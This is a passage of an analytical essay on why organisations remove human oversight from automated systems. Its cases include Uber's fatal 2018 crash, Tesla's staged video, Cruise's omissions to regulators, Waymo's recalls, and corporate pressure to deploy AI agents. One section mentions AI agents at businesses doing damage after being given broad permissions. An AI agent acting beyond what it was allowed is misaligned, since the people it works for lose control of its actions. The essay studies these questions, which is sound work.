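| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
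| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

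The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then, by design, delayed braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a crash would take very hard or very sudden braking, and it gave the system time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over. Nothing alerted the operator during that second. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before hitting Herzberg at 39 mph, the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

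The one-second delay probably mattered less than it seems. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking at once, it would still have hit her at 30 mph or more because of its limit on how quickly braking could build up. Under the looser limit Uber adopted later, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph. Predicting her path correctly would have helped far more. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

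The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies told investigators that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with the factory system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but in a British research centre's track test the factory system also avoided a dummy or slowed the car considerably. By December 2018 Uber had solved the radar problem by changing its own radars' frequency, which it could presumably have done before testing on public roads.

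Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each Uber test car. One watched the road while the other used a laptop to record what the system did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet, and told investigators that this had allowed it to run more cars. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before impact. NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. A camera filmed the operator throughout, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

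The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and overseeing operators poorly, and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. It attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board's report does not mention a demonstration.

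### What employees said about the chief executive's ride

Information about Uber's planned demonstration comes from press accounts. In November 2018, Business Insider published an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven unnamed current and former employees. They said the leaders of Uber's self-driving division feared that the company's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close it. The division was spending at least $600 million a year and was far behind its rivals. Its leaders had planned to take Khosrowshahi for a ride around April 2018, which staff called "Dara's ride", and to hold a large public demonstration at the end of that year.

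In November 2017 a member of the product team circulated a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at the year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers said by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. Some employees believed that leaders wanted a smooth ride to make Khosrowshahi think the car was more advanced than it was.

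The claim that the ride influenced the braking decision is an inference. In their email, the engineers gave safety as the reason, because a sudden manoeuvre could surprise other drivers and the operator was there to handle real threats. The accident record partly supports this. NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though NTSB did not say how many of these followed a needless stop. Other employees blamed poor communication between teams. Uber was also measuring comfort before Khosrowshahi arrived in August 2017. International Business Times' *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* describes figures from early that year, including the miles between "bad experiences" such as harsh braking.

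The engineers may have had both motives, since the same setting prevented false emergencies and made the ride smoother. Records of how often the car braked unnecessarily would help show whether safety alone could justify the setting. Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* prints what Khosrowshahi and the division's head, Eric Meyhofer, told staff about the investigation. Meyhofer called it sensational. Khosrowshahi said it did not truly reflect what had happened in the division, but admitted that Uber had "screwed up" and was radically changing how it developed and tested its cars. Neither addressed the planned ride.

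There is better evidence that schedule pressure influenced the removal of the second operator. *Uber employees were reportedly panicking* (Matousek) summarises New York Times reporting that Uber made this change around October 2017, while trying to launch a ride service as quickly as possible. Uber's total test mileage rose from one million in September 2017 to over three million by the time of the crash, which fits what the company told investigators about wanting more cars on the road. Some employees warned managers that a lone operator might lose concentration. An Uber spokesperson replied that the second person had been there to collect feedback, not for safety.

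Removing the second operator was probably also the more dangerous decision, because a colleague in the next seat would have noticed that the operator was watching a television show. But the pressure to remove the second operator seems to have come more from Uber's planned launch in Arizona than from the chief executive's ride. Uber intended to start a service there by December 2018, according to Fortune (2018).

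Some of Uber's decisions suggest that it cared about more than appearances. It stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017 to concentrate on development, and it halted testing on public roads after the crash. Leaders heard at a meeting in September 2018 that "we need to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019", but when road testing resumed that December, the cars had much less autonomy. Each car had two operators and working factory brakes, and drove no faster than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

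Before the crash, Uber met the first three conditions for escalation of commitment: it had spent heavily, it could have put a second person back in each car, and it had received bad news. Its cars were struggling to reach an internal target of 13 miles between operator interventions, and employees had objected to using lone operators. Efrati reports in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* that a manager gave a warning five days before Herzberg's death. Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, identifies him as Robbie Miller and says he wrote to top management about frequent accidents.

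The leaders' motive is less clear. If the employees were right, the division's leaders were trying to keep their funding, their reputations and jobs that paid directors around $1 million a year. They would have had much the same reasons even if the programme had cost little so far. The planned ride therefore looks more like a signal to a new boss than an attempt to justify past spending, although a leader who kept using lone operators to protect an announced launch date would have been escalating their commitment.

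### Why a good demonstration is weak evidence

Suppose a system completes 30 runs without failing. If it fails on a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰. That chance is 5% when the failure rate is about 9.5%, so at 95% confidence, 30 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%.

Dividing three by the number of runs without a failure gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The shortcut does not work for very small numbers of runs. Under the full formula, a single perfect ride rules out only failure rates above 95%.

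Uber's own target shows how little Khosrowshahi could have learned. The test route in Tempe was a loop of 11.2 miles. If a car needed help once every 13 miles on average, at random points, its chance of finishing a loop without help was

e^(−11.2/13), or about 42%.

A car that had only just met the target would have given him a perfect ride about four times in ten. The ride would still have been evidence of some progress. Morris (2017) reports in *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* that a year earlier operators had to take over every 0.8 miles, so a perfect ride would have been almost impossible then.

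Deaths are far too rare for any demonstration to measure their rate. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. If Uber's cars had covered their three million miles without killing anyone, that record would have ruled out only death rates above about one per million miles, more than 80 times the national figure.

These sums also hold only if the runs are typical of how people will use the system, and the organiser of a demonstration usually chooses the route. Suppose a car fails whenever someone crosses in the dark away from a crosswalk, which happens on one trip in 200. Thirty ordinary trips would have an 86% chance of missing the problem. Daytime trips on quiet streets would never reveal it, however many the car made. Even a realistic route helps only if engineers act on what happens there. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times before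 the crash, and the software still made no allowance for pedestrians who, like Herzberg, crossed away from a crosswalk.

Rehearsal weakens the evidence further. Engineers who practise on one route will correct the faults they find there, so the system improves more on that route than elsewhere. They can also repeat a demonstration until it succeeds. A team whose system fails on 10% of runs would need an average of about 226 runs to get 30 clean ones in a row, without improving anything. A team filming a car that needed help every 13 miles on average would have an 81% chance of at least one perfect loop in three takes. Viewers who see only the successful take cannot judge it without knowing how many others there were.

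A failed demonstration is much more informative than a successful one. If a system failed once in 10,000 runs, as its company claimed, the chance of seeing any failure in 30 runs would be 0.3%, so a single failure would cast serious doubt on the claim. The reporters who watched Denver's baggage carts crash learned more in one visit than they could have from a smooth test. An organisation that lets outsiders choose the conditions and count every attempt therefore takes a risk, so its success deserves more trust.

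A demonstration can also reward the less safe design. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a commentary on the leaked accounts, explains that a self-driving car cannot brake for every possible obstacle it detects, so its engineers must decide how certain a detection has to be before the car brakes. They can make the ride smoother simply by having the car brake for fewer possible obstacles.

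Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard for no reason on one ride in five and needs to make an emergency stop on one ride in 5,000. Over 30 demonstration rides, turning off hard braking would prevent about six unpleasant stops, and the chance that any of those rides needed an emergency stop would be only 0.6%. Over 50,000 rides, however, the car would need to make about ten emergency stops. Turning off hard braking might still be right for a prototype with an alert operator, because needless stops cause accidents too. But engineers would have to compare the harm from needless stops with the harm from missed emergency stops, and the audience at a demonstration will normally see only the needless ones.

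### Claiming autonomy that does not exist

An organisation that wants to look ready can also exaggerate what its system does without changing it. In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X and stated in the caption that the car was driving itself and that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted the video by claiming that "Tesla drives itself".

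Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in July 2022 that Tesla had staged the video to show abilities the system did not have, such as stopping at a red light, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023). Boing Boing (2023) reports that the car followed a predetermined route and that human drivers intervened to take control. Elluswamy said the aim was "to portray what was possible to build into the system", according to a Reuters report quoted in Xural's *Tesla's 2016 video promoting self-driving technology was staged, company's engineer testifies*. A company can reasonably show a prototype of a future product, but The Drive points out that the video's opening caption referred only to the present.

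Customers who believe a false claim of this kind may stop paying attention, so it can reduce human checking even if the company never changes the system. Elluswamy testified in a lawsuit by the family of Walter Huang, who died in a Tesla crash in 2018. According to Fortune (2023), federal investigators said that the car had not detected Huang's hands on the wheel at impact and that he might have been playing a game on his phone. This does not show that the video influenced him.

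Some companies have credited AI with work that people were doing. In January 2025, the SEC made formal findings about Presto Automation in a settlement with the company, whose drive-through system relied on workers abroad to enter orders. That April, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger with fraud. He had founded Nate, a shopping app that offered to complete purchases on any retailer's website with a single tap. Prosecutors alleged that Saniger raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed the purchases, when contractors in the Philippines were doing so by hand and the true rate of automation was effectively zero.

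These systems had less autonomy than their makers advertised, so the immediate victims were investors rather than people harmed by an unsupervised machine. Customers may be at risk later if a company tries to give its system the autonomy it advertised.

Suppose the company with the refund agent has announced that the agent works alone, while reviewers secretly still approve every action. At the agent's harmful error rate of 0.1%, removing the reviewers would cost the company $20,000 a month, so an honest company would keep them. But if there is a 2% chance each month that someone exposes the lie, and exposure would cost $2 million in penalties and lost customers, the lie adds an expected cost of $40,000 a month. If removing the reviewers ended this risk, the company would be $20,000 a month better off without them. The agent would be no safer, and customers would bear some of its errors.

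The company could also end the risk by admitting the truth. If the admission immediately cost $1 million in lost business, that would equal the cost of running the agent without reviewers for 50 months. A manager who expects to change jobs in two years might well prefer to remove the reviewers.

Removing the reviewers does not undo the earlier lie, though, and the SEC acted against Presto even after its remote workers had gone. It is also hard to show that a company removed people to live up to an old claim. Presto was short of money, and Tesla began its robotaxi service in 2025, almost nine years after its video, so both companies could have had many other reasons.

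A false claim of autonomy meets the first condition for escalation because the company has publicly committed itself. If tests then show that the system is not ready and managers remove the human check anyway to avoid a retraction, the case also meets the other three conditions. Managers could instead keep the check until the system is good enough, or correct the claim. A correction will usually do the company the least harm if it comes early, before many customers and investors have relied on the claim.

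## Did investors and rivals hasten the removal of human drivers?

Sunk costs alone cannot explain why some companies stopped funding self-driving projects while others carried on. General Motors, Ford, Volkswagen, Tesla and Google's parent company Alphabet all spent heavily on self-driving cars and promised them in public, as Uber did, and all later had setbacks. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the start-up they jointly controlled, in 2022, and GM stopped funding work on robotaxis (taxis with no human driver) at its subsidiary Cruise in 2024. Tesla and Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo carried on, and both now run robotaxis in several cities.

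### What SoftBank agreed to pay for

In May 2018 the Vision Fund, run by the Japanese company SoftBank, agreed to put $2.25 billion into Cruise. According to GM, the fund would pay $900 million at closing and the other $1.35 billion once Cruise's cars were "ready for commercial deployment", subject to regulatory approval. GM added $1.1 billion, and Fortune (2018) reported that the money was meant to get a taxi service running in 2019.

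Cruise missed that date. In early 2022 it opened driverless rides to the public, and Kyle Vogt, its co-founder and interim chief executive, announced that it had earned the second payment. Robotics 24/7's *Cruise to Get $1.35B More From SoftBank to Commercialize Autonomous Vehicles* quotes him as saying that SoftBank had promised the money for "when we started operating fully driverless cars". By his account, the payment depended on removing the driver, not on reaching a particular crash rate.

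IoT World Today's *GM Ups Stake in Cruise* reports that the driverless launch had triggered SoftBank's obligation to invest $1.35 billion, but that SoftBank never paid. In March 2022, GM (2022) announced that it was buying SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and investing the $1.35 billion itself.

The SoftBank deal gave Cruise a reason to remove its drivers, but there is little evidence that it made Cruise hurry. The $1.35 billion was an investment in return for shares, so it was worth less to Cruise than a bonus of the same size. Cruise also kept the public out of its driverless cars for more than two years after its target date, even though the money was still on offer. SoftBank was no longer an investor when Cruise's fleet grew quickly in 2023. By then GM's expectations probably mattered more, since it had told investors in 2021 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030.

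### How Cruise lost its permit

In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing companies, let Cruise charge for driverless rides at night in up to 30 cars. By August 2023 Cruise was running about 100 driverless cars in San Francisco by day and 300 at night.

By then, the city's fire department had recorded 55 incidents that year in which robotaxis got in the way of its crews. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said the cars were not ready, and city officials asked the commission to limit them. On 10 August the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides at any hour throughout the city. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars, asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed, but the remaining cars still ran without drivers.

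On 2 October 2023 a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car's software wrongly labelled the impact a side collision and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). Cruise said it was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles.

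The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise then told the authorities, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the state. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators the next day. Staff tried to show a 45-second video of the whole accident, but poor internet connections probably prevented the regulators from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, also left it out. Journalists saw a shorter video that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the woman.

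The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, the day GM reported its quarterly results (Fortune, 2024). The DMV complained that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise soon stopped its driverless cars across the country, and Vogt resigned in November.

In its report, Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude and a fixation on correcting news reports that Cruise's car had caused the accident. One executive wrote that night that "we are under siege". Cruise showed the full video to the city's police and fire departments, which would be odd if it planned to hide the dragging. Luu, who published notes on the report, thinks most of the news stories he read about it were written by people who had not read it.

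But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission makes the more innocent explanation harder to accept, at least for the written reports. Quinn Emanuel did not assess whether the cars were safe, so its report does not show whether Cruise removed its drivers too early.

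California has since acted on some of the fire department's complaints. In April 2026, the state's DMV announced new rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and clear their cars from an emergency zone within two minutes of an order, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

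### Two companies that stopped

GM kept funding Cruise after the suspension, adding $850 million in June 2024. Meanwhile, Cruise put cars back on the road in Phoenix with a safety driver in each. On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and moved the work to driver-assistance systems for its own cars. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

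GM may have spent too long on Cruise during those 14 months, but Cruise's cars had human drivers again by then. In Guenzel's study of mergers, sunk costs had less influence once the chief executive who made the purchase had left. GM, however, gave up on robotaxis under Mary Barra, who was also chief executive when it bought Cruise.

Ford and Volkswagen gave up earlier, after committing about $3.6 billion to Argo AI. Argo had begun running cars without drivers in Miami and Austin in May 2022, with employees as passengers. Its owners closed it that October, although no disaster had forced them to, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford said Argo had been unable to attract new investors, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, said profitable, fully autonomous cars at scale were a long way off.

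A lack of new investors led Argo to close rather than rush to remove its drivers. GM's reference to competition suggests that rivals can have a similar effect. A company that is falling behind might rush to remove its drivers, but it might also decide that it cannot win and spend its money elsewhere.

### Tesla's forecasts and its chief executive's pay

Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. In 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human monitor in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Musk then said that cars without monitors would operate in much of Austin by the end of the year. Tesla gave customers their first rides without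 a monitor in January 2026, in a small number of cars.

Tesla let many public dates pass without removing the human driver, which counts against the idea that a promise forces a company to launch. Missing a date may have done Tesla little harm, because investors had learned to expect delays after so many missed forecasts. A company that had never missed a date might feel more pressure to launch.

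In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award for Musk worth up to about $1 trillion. According to R&D World, it consists of 423.7 million shares in 12 parts. Each part requires Tesla to reach a new market value, from $2 trillion up to $8.5 trillion, and to meet another operational milestone. These milestones include a million robotaxis in commercial operation and 10 million subscriptions to Tesla's driving software, which private owners must still supervise. In an interview that the company filed with regulators, Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, called the goals ambitious and said they were also the company's own.

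The robotaxi milestone gives Musk less reason to hurry than it seems to. A table by the pay consultancy Meridian (2025) shows that the eleventh part of his pay award requires any 11 of the 12 milestones, so he could earn all but the last part without a million robotaxis. Tesla's fleet is also very far short of that number. The market-value targets may matter more, because investors' hopes for autonomy help support Tesla's share price. But the targets use averages over 30 days and six months, so a brief rise after a successful demonstration would not be enough to meet them.

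The board proposed the award only in September 2025, so it cannot explain the earlier forecasts or the launch in Austin. It could have influenced the removal of monitors two months after the vote. But Tesla had been planning that step for much longer, and its software may simply have improved.

### Tesla's record without monitors

James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that Tesla's cars had driven 380,000 miles without monitors by late July 2026 and more than a million by 3 September. Over 60% of those miles were therefore driven within about the previous six weeks. Also on 3 September, Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals.

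By December Tesla was claiming 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari writes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether these included supervised driving. He cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 vehicles, mostly in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser than in other states. Even 10 million unsupervised miles without a death would rule out only death rates more than 20 times the national average.

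Crash reports give earlier warning, but they are hard to interpret. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months or so. Judging whether the cars are worse than human drivers would also require knowing the miles driven, how serious the crashes were and who caused them. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles. If that is true, it is a worse sign than the crash count, because a growing fleet can have more crashes even if each car is getting safer.

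People still help to run these cars from a distance, so the software may not always be driving even when there is no monitor in the car. Remote operation also brings its own risks. In July, Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described four more Tesla crash reports to NHTSA, one of which Tesla had classed as a collision involving a remote operator.

The day after the Cybercab's first passenger rides, NHTSA said it was evaluating the car (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*). NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026) notes that the car lacks the steering wheel, mirrors and brake pedal that US rules normally require. Tesla can put a safety driver back in a Model Y overnight, but a safety driver couldn't steer or brake a Cybercab. If the Cybercab had a serious fault, Tesla would have to take the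 cars off the road, restrict where they go, or keep running them without a driver. Taking them off the road would be expensive, so the design could make escalation more tempting later.

### Waymo's stages and setbacks

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. It received California's first permit for driverless testing in 2018, according to *Waymo gets the green light to test fully driverless cars in California* (Hawkins, 2018). It opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2024, and began taking the public on freeways only in November 2025. When it enters a new area, it starts with closed-course trials and then tests in phases on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

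Kothari reports that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one more year to drive the next 10 million. By August 2026 it had passed 200 million. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company says it has 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that injure someone.

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers by dividing its crashes by its miles and estimating how often people crash on similar roads. The human rate is hard to estimate because many minor crashes go unreported and some streets are much more dangerous than others. Waymo also has an interest in the result. But the differences are so large that moderate errors in the estimate would not remove them. For injury crashes, the true human rate would have to be less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate to match the rate for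 Waymo's cars.

An excellent average can still hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 May | Waymo cars drove into active construction zones |
| Later in May | Waymo suspended freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami |
| June | Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after 13 incidents |
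| Later in the year | Freeway rides resumed |
| 5–6 November | Three cars entered a closed section of Route 101, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic |
| 11 November | California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | Waymo announced a halt to freeway rides in every state |
| 19 November | Waymo filed two more recalls |

The May suspension came a day after Waymo stopped all service in four southern cities because its cars were driving into floodwater, according to SFist (2026). Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that the June recall was the sixth for Waymo's fleet. The November recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

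A spokesman told KQED that California's DMV acted because the incidents had continued after the earlier restrictions and repairs (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The company was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

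Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses that were letting children on or off. Most of the violations came after the update, so NHTSA is now examining whether it failed. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

Waymo was therefore too confident in at least one repair, and probably two. But it voluntarily narrowed its cars' autonomy in May, and in November it stopped freeway rides in states where California's order did not apply. It continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which let it keep working on the problem without exposing road crews to driverless cars.

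### Which decisions were escalation?

All of these companies meet two conditions of the four-part test for escalation, because they had made commitments and had the power to put people back in their cars. Their decisions differ in the bad news that came first, the effect on autonomy and the likely motive:

| Decision | Bad news beforehand | Effect on autonomy | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argo's owners close it, 2022 | Profits far off, no new investors | Ended | Future returns |
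| Cruise expands, 2023 | Fire department's complaints | Same cars, used more widely | Unclear: revenue, rivalry or past promises |
| GM ends robotaxi funding, 2024 | Crash and lost permit | Already reduced, then ended | Future returns |
| Tesla removes monitors, 2026 | Crashes and traffic errors | Widened | Unclear: promises, pay, cost or better software |
| Waymo resumes freeway rides, 2026 | Construction-zone incidents | Restored after a repair | Probably trust in the repair |

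Cruise in 2023 is the strongest candidate, though the case is incomplete. It kept its cars driverless after hearing the fire department's objections, and two months later its executives were intensely worried about how the company looked. But a newcomer with the same cars and the same permit would also have wanted to expand before Waymo did. Cruise had also driven millions of miles without injuring a pedestrian, which was evidence in its favor.

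Tesla's long history of public promises is consistent with escalation of commitment, but no internal records so far show that managers removed monitors to honour those promises. Rivalry is an equally plausible reason. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk declared victory in October 2026 after Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for a single week. Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles nationally. A chief executive who celebrates weekly mileage gives staff a reason to put more cars on the road without monitors, and that reason would be just as strong if the programme had cost little.

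### Why failures alone are misleading

Suppose that officials or engineers warn 100 companies about their self-driving cars. Six of the 60 companies that ignore the warning have a serious crash, as do four of the 40 that heed it. An investigator who studies only the ten crashes will find that six of the companies had ignored a warning, and may conclude that ignoring it caused their crashes. But the crash rate was 10% in both groups, which the investigator could discover only by also counting the companies that did not crash.

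Studying only successes causes the opposite mistake. Suppose that finishing a self-driving system will cost another $10 billion and that success would be worth $100 billion. With a 20% chance of success, companies that continue will gain $10 billion on average, even though four in five will fail. With a 5% chance, they will lose $5 billion on average, but one in 20 will succeed and look far-sighted. The outcomes alone therefore don't prove that Alphabet was right to persist with Waymo, which succeeded, or that GM was wrong to buy Cruise, which failed.

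A fairer test of Alphabet's decision to keep funding Waymo uses only what people knew at the time. Companies testing in California had to report how often a safety driver took over from the software. Waymo's cars averaged about 1,200 miles between these takeovers in 2015, 11,000 in 2018 and 30,000 in 2020. Those figures gave Alphabet a good reason to continue, because each round of spending was producing a better system.

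But Cruise's figures improved just as impressively, from about 1,250 miles between takeovers in 2017 to 28,500 in 2020. Someone comparing the two companies in early 2021 would have had no clear reason to expect one to succeed and the other to close. The measure was also poor, because the companies drove on different roads and had some freedom in deciding which takeovers to report. It was enough to justify continued investment in both, but not to show when either could safely remove its drivers.

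Waymo's gradual approach was a better reason for confidence, and it was visible in advance. If a company removes drivers in one small area first, its mistakes harm fewer people and it learns something before it expands. Alphabet's wealth made this easier because it could fund a decade of slow progress. A start-up with 18 months of cash could have made the same judgement about safety and run out of money before it finished.

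Even this comparison covers only a few famous companies. To estimate how much investors or rivals hasten the removal of drivers, researchers would need removal dates, test results and funding deadlines for every company that tried, including those that closed without a crash.

### Does waiting cost lives?

Many supporters of robotaxis argue that delay is dangerous because people drive badly. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and a robotaxi has 82% fewer, as Waymo says its cars do. Postponing a service that would replace 10 million miles of human driving would then cause about 33 extra injury crashes.

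That argument assumes the cars are already as good as Waymo's. If a new system were 50% worse than human drivers, the same 10 million miles would cause 20 extra crashes. A company that cared only about the number of injury crashes should then launch if it thought the chance that its system was the good one was above

20 ÷ (20 + 33), or about 38%.

This threshold is surprisingly low, so demanding near-certainty before any launch could do harm. But a company can also carry the same passengers with a monitor in each car, rather than launching without monitors or waiting. This keeps most of the benefit if the software is good and limits the damage if it is bad. Monitors can be inattentive, as Uber's operator was, but even an imperfect one can stop a car that is dragging someone.

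The main drawback of monitors is their cost. If a monitor costs $30 an hour and a car averages 15 miles an hour, supervision adds $2 a mile, or $20 million over 10 million miles. That expense could slow a company's growth, and slower growth would mean more deaths if its cars were much safer than human drivers. The argument for removing monitors quickly is therefore strong for a company with Waymo's record on ordinary streets, but much weaker for one with a few hundred thousand driverless miles, which does not yet know whether its cars are safer.

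The long-run stakes are far greater. Nearly 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If self-driving cars eventually prevented 80% of those deaths, bringing their general use forward by one week would save about 600 lives. Removing monitors early might speed general use by making the service cheaper sooner, but it could also delay it if a bad crash turned the public and regulators against the cars. Cruise never ran a driverless service for the public again after October 2023, so if its cars were safer than human drivers, its silence about the dragging helped deprive the public of that benefit.

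## Are businesses giving AI agents too much authority for the same reasons?

Many chief executives say they must show results from AI or risk their jobs, and some large companies have pushed staff to use it more. But this pressure does not clearly explain the best-known cases in which AI agents at businesses did damage. In some, people had accidentally given the agent broad permissions. Most of the evidence comes from companies' own statements, press leaks and surveys paid for by firms that sell AI software.

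### Executives who fear for their jobs

Harris Poll has twice surveyed chief executives for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI systems. Fortune (2025) reports that 74% of the 500 executives in the first survey, in Europe and the United States, said they could lose their jobs within two years if AI did not bring measurable gains. Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) reports that 80% of the 900 executives in the second survey said their jobs would be at risk by the end of 2026. The second survey added the United Arab Emirates and three Asian countries, which could account for some of the rise. Dataiku's figures also warrant some caution because its announcement gives the share of executives under board pressure to deliver AI results as 62% in one place and 67% in another.

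The share of executives confident about deploying agents at scale fell from 41% to 31% in a year, but 83% planned to put agents into full production in 2026. This may be escalation, though agents in full production can still need a person's approval, which 51% of the executives required for business-critical decisions. More of them worried about spending too much on AI (65%) than too little (35%). Dataiku sells tools for both building and controlling agents, so it benefits from fears of falling behind and of losing control.

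Fear of dismissal can lead executives to give an AI agent too much autonomy, regardless of how much the company has already spent on it. If the managers of the refund agent think its error rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.03%, dropping the approval step would lose the company an average of $6,000 a month. But suppose the board will dismiss the chief executive unless the agent's costs fall this year. The chief executive then has a 50% chance of keeping the job if the company drops the step, and no chance otherwise.

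The same fear can make executives careful. Three-quarters of respondents to the 2026 survey expected a fellow chief executive to lose their job over a failed AI strategy or an AI crisis. Executives who think a public failure is the greater danger have a good reason to keep the reviewers. In a separate Dataiku survey of 600 chief information officers, 74% said their role was at risk without measurable gains from AI. However, Dataiku (2026) also reports that trouble explaining what AI systems had done was delaying or stopping projects.

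### Targets for using AI

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI tools each week and tracked their use on internal leaderboards, according to a Financial Times report that Tom's Hardware summarises. Amazon said this data would not affect performance reviews, but several employees believed managers were watching it.

An employee at Meta ranked about 85,000 workers by how many tokens (the fragments of text that AI models process) they used. Fortune (2026) reports that they used more than 60 trillion in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker. A software engineer at Microsoft admitted to *The Pulse*, a newsletter from The Pragmatic Engineer, that they were inflating their own use to avoid appearing to use too little AI.

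Managers cannot easily see how well people use AI, so they count tokens. Once some employees inflate their count, a colleague who uses AI only where it helps seems to be falling behind. Employees can raise their count by letting an agent work unattended for hours, but not by stopping to read its work. Some Amazon employees raised theirs with MeshClaw, an in-house agent platform that can start the release of new code. A usage target can therefore lead employees to give agents more autonomy even if nobody has judged the agents ready for it. These employees are signalling to their managers and have no earlier commitment to defend.

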